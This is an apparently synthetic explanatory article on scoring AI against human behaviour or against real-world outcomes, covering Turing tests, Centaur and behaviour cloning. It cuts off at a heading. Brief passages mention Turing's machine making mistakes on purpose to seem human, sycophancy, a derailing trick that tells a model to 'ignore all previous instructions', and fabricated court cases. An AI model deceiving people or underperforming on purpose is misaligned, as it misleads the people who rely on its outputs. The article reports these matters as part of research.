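# Human behaviour and prediction of the world as benchmarks for AI

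## What it means to judge a machine against people or against the world

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need a standard for telling better systems from worse ones. They can judge a system by whether it answers, chooses or moves as people do, or by whether its predictions about the world come true. The two standards give the same result on many tasks, because people are right about most everyday matters. Where people make mistakes or disagree with one another, a change that makes a system more like people can also make it less accurate.

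### One forecast, two scores

In an invented example, people in a town say "it will rain" 80% of the time on days with a certain kind of sky, but rain falls on 60% of those days. Given a picture of such a sky, system A outputs 0.8 and system B outputs 0.6.

The usual score for a probability is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what occurred. Lower is better. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. With natural logarithms, system A's loss is 0.2231 (−ln 0.8) on a day when the event happens and 1.6094 (−ln 0.2) on a day when it does not. System B's loss is 0.5108 (−ln 0.6) when the event happens and 0.9163 (−ln 0.4) when it does not. Each system's average loss therefore depends on whether the event being scored is a person saying "it will rain" or the rain itself.

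| | Average loss against what people say (80% of days) | Average loss against the weather (60% of days) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (0.8) | 0.8 × 0.2231 + 0.2 × 1.6094 = 0.500 | 0.6 × 0.2231 + 0.4 × 1.6094 = 0.778 |
| System B (0.6) | 0.8 × 0.5108 + 0.2 × 0.9163 = 0.592 | 0.6 × 0.5108 + 0.4 × 0.9163 = 0.673 |

System A has the lower loss against people, and system B has the lower loss against the weather. Average log loss is lowest when the predicted number equals the actual frequency, so the same formula gives a best number of 0.8 for the townspeople and 0.6 for the rain. These produce losses of 0.500 and 0.673, the lowest that any fixed number can reach in each column. The first is lower because the townspeople are more predictable than the rain, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

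The columns differ in their ground truth, the outcome or fact used to check an answer. A system that can give two numbers doesn't have to choose between them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that treats "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as separate statements, each with its own probability. Such a system could give 0.8 to "a townsperson will say it will rain" and 0.6 to "it will rain", and could treat the first as evidence about the second. The design is still a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts text into claims and facts must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm for it.

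### Human-like and human-level

Human-likeness is how closely a system's behaviour, including its errors and variation, matches that of people. Human-level performance is scoring as well as people on a task, by whatever method. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A program can be human-level without being human-like if it solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use. A system that makes the mistakes people make, and is unsure where they are unsure, can be human-like even if it scores below them. The paper's definition of human-likeness covers only behaviour, so a system with internal workings quite unlike a brain's could still qualify.

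Ying and colleagues argue that human responses are the only sensible ground truth for some questions. No measurement settles whether a joke is funny or an act is permissible. Proving theorems and predicting protein structures have right answers, so copying human errors could make a system worse at them. Perception can fall in between. People disagreed strongly about the colour of a dress in a well-known photograph, although anyone could measure the dress's actual colour. A human-like system would reproduce this disagreement instead of naming the actual colour, as an accurate system would.

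Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have a single official answer for each item, even where the subject is a matter of opinion. To test how well these answers match people's judgments, Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, and had 117 participants rate the possible answers on sliders. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants gave one remark in that test, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", an average supportiveness rating of 69.4 out of 100, although its official label is "unsupportive".

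Ying and colleagues picked these nine because they thought the topics were subjective, so the 69.7% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for benchmarks in general. Still, the supportiveness item shows the risk of relying on an answer key. No fact in the world makes "unsupportive" correct, and most participants leaned the other way, so a system that learned to give the official answer would not get better at matching people or predicting the world.

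### People as a match, a baseline and a jury

"Compared with humans" can mean several things, depending on what the people in the comparison are there to do.

One way to judge a machine against people is to treat their answers as the target. A researcher collects the distribution of human answers, mistakes included, and measures how closely the system matches it. System A does well by this measure.

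People may instead provide a score for the system to reach. The people and the system take the same test, the researcher marks both against the same ground truth, and the people's score becomes the human baseline. Their individual answers no longer matter. If the townspeople are right about rain on 70% of days, a system that is right on 75% has beaten them, whichever days it gets wrong.

A human baseline depends heavily on who took the test and how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and sampling adults who represent the population and have at least an upper secondary education. That is reasonable, but a sample of specialists would give a different baseline and a different headline result. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to using any single baseline because "human-level"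 claims shift with the benchmark and the sample. It proposes a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of capability and knowledge. Level 0 means that nearly everyone succeeds, and level 5 means that about one person in B⁵ does, where B is a number fitted to human test results. If B were 10, level 5 would mean one person in 100,000.

The last role is judge. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes annotators, who label the test questions before the system sees them, from evaluators, who rate what the system produced. Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers side by side, relies on evaluators. The order in which the answers appear, among other things, can sway their verdicts. Approval also differs from both likeness to people and accuracy. The townspeople might prefer system A because it agrees with them, or might prefer some other system that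 always promises sun. Bengio and colleagues accordingly treat telling users what they want to hear and repeating what people say as separate faults, and want their predictor to have neither.

A single test can use people both to set the standard and to judge whether an AI meets it. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how much paid remote work AI can do, uses as its standard a human professional's work that the original client accepted. Human evaluators then decide whether the AI's work meets that standard, which it can do without resembling the professional's.

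### Testing a system and training one

Engineers can also use the same standards to train a system, by adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its loss on some body of data. A model given only the sky as input will end up near 0.8 if the data record what the townspeople said, and near 0.6 if the data come from a rain gauge.

For systems that act, the two targets correspond to two kinds of model. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. (Researchers also use "world model" more loosely, for video generators and simulators among other things.) Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows how alike the training can be. Suppose one has recordings of people driving, each divided into steps: the history so far *h*, the driver's action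 *a*, and the next observation *o*. Leaving out the driver's task for simplicity, the two training objectives are:

- for the policy, make the sum of log π(*a* | *h*) as large as possible;
- for the world model, make the sum of log p(*o* | *h*, *a*) as large as possible.

The negative of each sum is a total log loss. The policy's loss is measured against what the driver did, and the world model's loss is measured against what the road looked like afterwards. Training a policy this way is called behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a demonstrator did. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the whole step, π(*a* | *h*) × p(*o* | *h*, *a*), so one model trained on complete recordings can learn the policy and the world model at once.

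A system's training target can differ from its test. Engineers train language models largely on text that people wrote, then test them on arithmetic or on forecasts of real events. One cannot conclude from the training target that such a model behaves like a person, or from a good human-likeness score that it learned by copying people. Either may be true, but each requires a separate measurement.

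The two uses can also be hard to separate in practice. If engineers release several versions of a system and keep whichever scores best, the score shapes the system even though nobody trained on it directly. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection in their design. A predictor selected for low error after release might score well because its predictions made the predicted events more likely.

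### From predicting a person to acting as one

A model could predict a driver's next action from the driver's past actions and the view of the road. While the driver drives, the model is a forecaster, and its errors harm no one. If we connect its output to the steering wheel and let it draw each action from the probabilities it computes, it becomes an imitator. It still computes P(next action | past actions, past observations), but the system now performs the action it predicts.

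This change can cause problems that are easy to miss. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many rounds of this game but never sees what the expert knew.

The model forecasts correctly. Before the expert moves, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it rightly predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because the expert's choice carries information about the prize's location.

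When the model imitates the expert, it has to choose a box itself. It picks at random, since it gives each box a probability of 1/2. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and so again predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. Half the time the box contains a frog. The log loss is then −ln 0, which is infinite, because the model gave the frog probability 0.

Ortega and colleagues remedy this with the mathematics of cause and effect. They treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), which can affect what comes later but gives no information about what came before. If θ is the location of the prize, the faulty calculation uses P(θ = *a* | *a*) = 1, whereas the correct one uses P(θ = *a* | do(*a*)) = P(θ = *a*) = 1/2. The predicted chance of a prize is then also 1/2. If the model can see θ for itself, the two calculations agree and plain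 imitation works. The problem therefore arises when demonstrators know things that the recordings leave out.

In their first phase of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so they automatically learn to imitate it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes this as turning observations into behaviour, because a model that observes that the next letter is "a" learns to output "a". He argues that brains can't do this directly, since hearing a word produces expectations about sound, while saying it takes commands to the mouth. Later training may change the relation between prediction and imitation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with this later training respond differently to text they generated themselves, spreading their probability over fewer continuations.

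Even a perfect imitation doesn't show what the imitator could do if it were not imitating. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) compares a language model to an actress who works out which mistakes a particular person would make and then performs them on stage. She may not be prone to those mistakes herself.

People are part of the world, which further complicates the distinction between the two benchmarks. What a voter will choose tomorrow is a fact about the future, and a model that gives good probabilities for what people will say is an accurate model of part of the world. The first column of the rain table is therefore a forecasting score too. Bengio and colleagues rely on this overlap, since they want a predictor that can foresee human plans and deceptions without adopting them. Human text also records more than human habits. Yudkowsky's examples are news stories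 and the results sections of scientific papers, where predicting the next words can require predicting what happened that day or how the experiment turned out.

Whether a system should be judged against people or against the world depends on what it is asked. If it is asked what a townsperson will say about tomorrow's weather, the townsperson's words are the ground truth. But if it is asked whether it will rain, those words are only evidence, and a researcher who scores the system against them is measuring its agreement with the townsperson rather than its accuracy about the weather.

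### Turing's game and the engineers' models

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the best-known proposal for judging machines against people. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator has to say which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Researchers have since run versions of the game with modern language models.

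Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail his test because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be made to pass. He also saw that passing might require wrong answers. An interrogator could identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, so a well-programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the reply is 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but the reply is a fairly good imitation of a person adding in their head.

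In the same paper, Turing observed that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can predict what a machine with a finite number of states will do next, if the computer has the complete table of the machine's rules. The computer can then imitate the machine by giving the predicted output as its own answer, and so take the machine's place in the game without the interrogator noticing.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) stresses that the imitation game counts only outputs as evidence. A system that reasons its way to an answer therefore receives the same verdict as one that finds it in a vast table, and he argues that AI benchmarks have inherited this limitation. If he is right, the problem also affects comparisons with the world, because a log loss against the weather depends on the number the system outputs and not on how the system produced it.

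Judging a model by how well it predicts what happens next has a separate history in engineering, where the concern was seldom human behaviour. An autopilot, for example, has to predict how its commands will affect the aircraft. Zhu traces today's world models to several techniques for problems of this kind. In system identification, engineers record a machine's states and the commands it received, then fit the model that best predicts each next state. The Kalman filter estimates a state that nobody can observe directly. It predicts the state from the previous estimate and the last command, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again from the resulting state.

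Model-based reinforcement learning took up the same idea. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and in the model-based branch a learned model can supply simulated experience in place of real trials. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 is an early example, and Sutton now argues that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Engineers in this tradition used predictions to choose good actions, but Zhu cautions that accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions. A model might predict almost every pixel of a video correctly and still lose track of the cup that a robot has to pick up, while a much cruder model that follows the cup could control the robot well.

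## Tests of whether a machine behaves like a person

Researchers measure human-likeness in two main ways. They ask a judge to tell a machine's answers from a person's, as Turing proposed, or they collect answers from many people and calculate how closely the machine's answers match. The first result depends on what the judge notices, and the second on which people the researchers chose and how they summarised the answers.

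### Judges who try to spot the machine

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran Turing's game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the person, so guessing would give 50%.

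Some systems received only background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

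| System | Win rate, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both systems with personas passed, and that these were the first to pass a standard three-party version of the test. This is right by Turing's criterion, since interrogators could not reliably pick out the person. As a measure of likeness, though, the best score is 50%, because interrogators would choose a system half the time if it wrote exactly as the human participants did. By this reasoning Llama, at 56%, was a closer match than GPT-4.5, at 73%. A very high win rate shows that a system fits the judges' idea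 of a person better than people do, so GPT-4.5's messages must have differed from real people's in some way that interrogators took for a sign of humanity.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were also among the most accurate, which helps to explain why the persona includes not knowing much. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

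A study from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard shows how much such results depend on the test format. For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning images, giving word associations and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, listing three objects in it, and moving one's gaze across it. The researchers ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In the standard format, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

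Zhang and colleagues summarise the verdicts in a number they call imitation detectability:

D = ½ [p(H | H) + p(M | M)].

Here p(H | H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and p(M | M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine. D is 1 if judges are always right and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. Averaged over the AI models, human judges scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on all six tasks, only slightly better than chance.

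The result reversed in live conversations, where judges who could ask their own questions of a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the machine every time. The model sometimes refused a question by explaining that it was an AI, and it handled technical jargon that most people would find hard. Judges were still right every time when the human participants tried to pass for machines. In a later round with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards were switched off, judges did make mistakes, though fewer in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 are both old models now, but the contrast still matters for reading newer results, because a claim that an AI "passes the Turing test" means little without the format, the prompt and the kind of judge.

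### Software as the judge

The ten AI judges were mostly simple classifiers. For the language tasks, Zhang and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, to tell human answers from machine answers. Four of the tasks allow a direct comparison of detectability.

| Task | Human judges | Trained classifier |
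|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Conversation | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Object lists | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The classifier judged captions without the images, and conversations from single sentences. It did better than people on word associations but worse on colours.

Part of this advantage came from training. The classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, while most human judges received no feedback. When Zhang and colleagues cut the classifier's training to the small number of examples that some human judges had received, people did better on captions and colours, the two were about equal on conversation, and the classifier stayed ahead on the other three tasks.

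Even so, the classifiers show that a human judge's failure to notice a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Of the conversation models, a chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect but the easiest for the classifier. Human judges also did no better than chance at noticing when the researchers had laid a recorded eye-movement pattern over the wrong picture, so fooling them about eye movements is a very easy test for a model to pass.

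Zhang and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the ability to imitate people and ordinary performance scores, though this finding comes from image captioning alone, a narrower basis than the rest of the study. For instance, a model called GIT had better captioning scores than one called BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. The captioning scores, BLEU and CIDEr, measure overlap with captions that people wrote. The imitation tests and the captioning scores therefore both use people as the standard. The result shows that matching human answers is different from passing as human, but it doesn't show how human-likeness relates to accuracy about the world.

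### Predicting what people will choose

The statistical approach replaces the judge with a score for how well a model predicts human answers. The most ambitious such model so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, includes experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning.

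Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, froze its parameters and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained only the new parameters, in one pass through the data. The training loss counted only the words that recorded a participant's choice, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions. They then tested it on other people's choices, which is like training a model on some of the townspeople in the rain example and testing it on others.

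The main test used the 10% of participants in each experiment who had been held back from training. Further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average log loss on human choices (lower is better) for Centaur, the original Llama, and models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
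| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's actual choice (e^−0.44, a geometric mean), against 57% for the psychologists' models. This is a real improvement, but much of human choice remains unpredicted. The 0.98 in the third row probably makes the psychologists' model look worse than it is, because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a two-option task and carried its settings over unchanged to a task with three options. Its loss was only slightly better than the 1.10 (ln 3) that comes from guessing evenly among three options.

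Centaur can also produce behaviour by using its own earlier predictions as the history for its next choice. In a gambling task, it scored 54.1 on average, and people scored 52.8. In another task, which separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded, its simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two. In a game where participants predict another player's moves, it correctly predicted human players 64% of the time and an artificial player with matching statistics 35% of the time. People in the original study had shown the same pattern, though it would be a weakness in a system meant only to predict accurately.

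Independent tests suggest that Centaur learned more than the quirks of the experiments in Psych-101. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine studies in which programmers read code and answered questions, a subject far from anything in Psych-101. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama did. They also removed parts of the input to check whether Centaur had merely learned general habits, such as people's tendency to repeat their last answer. Centaur depended less than Llama on participants' earlier answers and gained more from information about the task, which is evidence against that explanation.

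### Whether prediction explains anything

Many cognitive scientists object that a model can predict behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes this case by comparing Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to write a general theory of the mind as a computer program. These programs specify mechanisms, such as how a memory fades, so they rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of this kind allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. If a network like Centaur were trained on data with that pattern, it could probably learn to predict them as well as it predicts real data. Its success with real data therefore does little to explain why human memory fades.

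Orr and colleagues also doubt that the comparison is fair. In a go/no-go task, people see signals and must quickly press a key for some and hold back for others. Centaur instead reads a written account of the task. Binz and colleagues had not given people this written version, so differences between Centaur's responses and the participants' could reflect the change in the task as well as differences between the model and people.

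Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) go further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, arguing that Centaur performs one task, not 160, because in every experiment it reads the start of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. This description of Centaur as a reader seems right, and it fits the distinction between predicting what a driver will do and driving. The conclusion about generality is less convincing because it depends on defining a task to include the procedure used to solve it. Under that definition, a system with a single general procedure would not count as general, however many problems it could solve.

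Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested other language models that had not been trained on people's choices in the planning task described above and were given only information about its structure. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing this task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues report similarly high agreement with the scans from models not trained on people's choices. If different systems fit the same choices and scans, a good fit can't show that any one of them works as a brain does.

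A good predictor can help researchers find an explanation, even if it isn't one itself. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe what the participants were doing. It suggested that they chose the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tied, followed the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. But Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion against the rule's 181.7. Lower scores are better on this measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters.

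The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had missed. In all of them, the participant had picked the product that a more reliable expert liked, even though it had fewer positive ratings. Suppose the best expert likely only product A, and the two least reliable experts like only product B. The rule always picks B, by two ratings to one, but some people pick A. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting positive ratings and trusting the better experts, and the score fell to 71.7. The new formula predicts as well as Centaur, and its description of how people choose is easy to read.

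Even if this reply is right, much of the objection stands, because the explanation is the formula, not Centaur. Centaur showed that the remaining errors were predictable and where to look for them. Without such a model, researchers can't easily tell a flaw in their theory from randomness in human choice. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. As a benchmark for human-likeness, Centaur shows how much of human behaviour is predictable but leaves open how people produce it.

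### How current models compare

Unlike most models, Centaur was specially trained on human choices. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely ordinary models match people. Their collection, CogGym, contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on everyday reasoning, such as judging what someone believes, who is to blame or where a ball will roll. They gave these to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with instructions and answer options matched to those the human participants had seen.

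The main score is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers across the items of an experiment. It is 1 if the two sets of averages rise and fall in exact proportion. Wu and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score by splitting the human participants into random halves, comparing the halves, and correcting for their smaller size. A second score, divergence, compares the full distributions of answers and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1.

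| Format | Best model's R² | Human reference | Best model's divergence | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Larger models matched people better in every format. Newer models did too, but among those with public weights this was mostly because newer models tend to be larger. The same 50 models improved much faster on tests of science, mathematics and coding, where top scores are now near the maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because training works better for subjects in which a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for questions such as how much blame a careless driver deserves.

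The gap is probably real, though somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.84 is a fairer ceiling than the split halves provide, because the new participants, like anyone trying to predict the original results, were outside the original sample.

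Wu and colleagues found no sign that the models looked unlike people simply because they reason better. In the eleven experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also matched people more closely in experiments where it did better relative to them. However, eleven experiments are few, and Wu and colleagues had deliberately collected tasks that people do well. A model has to be right to match people who are usually right, so these tasks can't settle whether better reasoning makes a model look less like people on tasks they usually get wrong.

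Both CogGym scores, R² and divergence, have limitations. R² does not detect constant errors. If people rate three acts 20, 40 and 60 for blame and a model rates them 40, 60 and 80, R² is a perfect 1. Divergence would detect this error, but models give nearly the same answer each time, so Wu and colleagues asked them to state a distribution over the possible answers and scored that. The divergence figures therefore describe the spread a model can report, which may be much wider than the spread of its own answers.

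### Which people, and which answers

All these scores are valid only if the human side of the comparison is sound, and often nobody has checked. Ying and colleagues, whose participants often disagreed with the official answers, point out that some benchmarks presented as tests of human-like thinking contain no human data. The developers of these benchmarks adapt a puzzle from psychology, write down the answer they consider correct, and count how often a model gives it.

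In the popular Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for an object where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Psychologists use the test to find the age at which children understand that beliefs can be false. A language model may have already read the test and its answer many times. The test also covers only a small part of understanding other minds, for which one review found 220 different tasks and measures.

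Researchers lose information about how people disagree when they average human answers or keep only the majority's choice. On some items about irony and fantasy, Ying and colleagues found participants clustered at both ends of the scale, with each group confident. If half of the people answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly but agrees with no one. They recommend comparing whole distributions and asking people separately how confident they are. Many of their participants were sure of a middling rating, so a 60 can mean "somewhat supportive" as well as "I don't know".

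A model can match the distribution of human answers to every question and still fail to simulate individual people. If half the people in a town answer yes to two moral questions and the other half answer no to both, a model that picks each answer at random, with a 50% chance of yes, matches both distributions. But half of its simulated residents answer yes to one question and no to the other, which no real resident does. Ying and colleagues therefore want models that stay consistent when they play a particular person, and that reproduce the population by simulating many such individuals. Centaur's data don't yet allow much of this, because they mostly leave out age, personality and social background. They also come largely from Western, educated and relatively rich participants, so Centaur's scores mainly measure how well it matches that group.

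### Exams built for people

A different problem arises when developers give machines an exam designed for humans and interpret the score as they would a person's. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

Their argument rests on a condition called measurement invariance. Psychologists treat a test as a set of visible answers that reflect a hidden trait, such as extraversion. In the simplest model, the answer to item *i* is

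Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. Test designers estimate these numbers from a sample of people. The test is invariant for a group *g* if F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. If this fails for machines, the same score can mean one thing for a person and another for a machine.

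Scores on personality tests can easily mislead. Many tests contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scale for the second. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything. The first item counts as 4 and the second as 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is 3. Human averages on one widely used test run from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait. The model's score looks like an ordinary person's, although the model has agreed with two contradictory statements. Sühr and colleagues note that some language models answer in roughly this way, and that models' answers vary in a different pattern from people's.

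The argument is weaker for exams of knowledge, but it still applies. A law graduate who passes the bar exam probably also has skills that the exam doesn't test, such as knowing not to invent a court case, but a language model may pass without them. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge punished for citing cases that an AI had made up. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and a model's exam score is still good evidence that it can answer that kind of question. But the score isn't good evidence that the model has the other skills we would expect of a person who earned it.

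### Proposed replacements

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for AI from scratch. Researchers would look for the ways in which models differ from one another, define traits from those differences, and check that the resulting scores predict behaviour elsewhere. This would replace asking how anxious or trusting a model is. Some of the work is easier with machines than with people, because a researcher can give the same model the same question with the answers reordered, or train several models on the same material before an exam so that they all start with equal knowledge.

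Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has unsolved problems. Test design starts from a population, and nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, so treating them as independent would overstate how varied the sample is. It is also unclear whether one model counts as an individual or, since it can play many characters, as a group. Finally, a test that takes years to validate may describe models that nobody uses any more.

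Another option is to keep measuring similarity but stop treating people as the fixed reference. Ying and colleagues point to researchers in comparative cognition, who study the minds of different species and want tests of AI that avoid human-centred assumptions. The mathematics for this already exists. For multiple-choice questions, CogGym builds its divergence on the Jensen–Shannon formula:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

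KL divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is the true one. Swapping the two distributions generally changes KL, but it doesn't change symmetric measures built from KL, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence. With a symmetric measure, neither distribution has to be the standard, and either can represent a group of people or a model. In a similar approach, Binz and colleagues placed people and several language models on a map according to how similarly they behaved on ten measures, such as how much a system explores. Such a map can show that two models resemble each other more than either resembles people, which a single human-likeness score would not show. But it gives only distances, so somebody still has to decide which direction is an improvement.

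If an AI system is meant to help people, developers can also test the person and the system together. Ying and colleagues defend human-like AI partly by arguing that people work better with a partner whose actions they can predict. This is plausible, and developers can check it by comparing the pair's performance with that of each member alone.

Testing how well a person and an AI answer questions together need not favour human-like AI. Suppose the person answers 70% of questions correctly and the AI 80%. If the AI is wrong only where the person is also wrong, both fail on 20% of questions, and the pair can't get more than 80% by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and a pair that always recognised the better answer would reach 94%. The human and software judges in the Kreiman laboratory's study also made different errors, since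 the software easily identified the chatbot that people found hardest to spot. Real pairs will fall short of 94% because people don't always know when to trust the machine, though they may judge this better if it thinks more as they do. The pair's score therefore reflects both how much their errors differ and how well the person knows when to trust the machine.

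## Learning by copying human actions

Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of what people did. The model can predict a person's actions very accurately and still act badly, because its own mistakes lead it into situations the person never faced.

### From recordings to a policy

To clone a driver's behaviour, engineers record each situation *x*, such as the camera image and the speed, and the action *a*, such as how far the driver turned the wheel. They then adjust a neural network to make its total log loss on the recorded actions as small as possible:

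Σᵢ Σₕ −log π(aₕⁱ | xₕⁱ).

Here *i* counts the recordings, *h* counts the steps in each, and π is the policy. The formula does not depend on whether the car arrived or crashed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the same objective is the basis for training language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

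In training, every image came from a position that a human driver had reached. Once the trained policy drives the car, its earlier actions affect each image it receives. If it lets the car drift towards the verge, it receives an image unlike any in the recordings and has no example of how to steer back.

### How small errors compound

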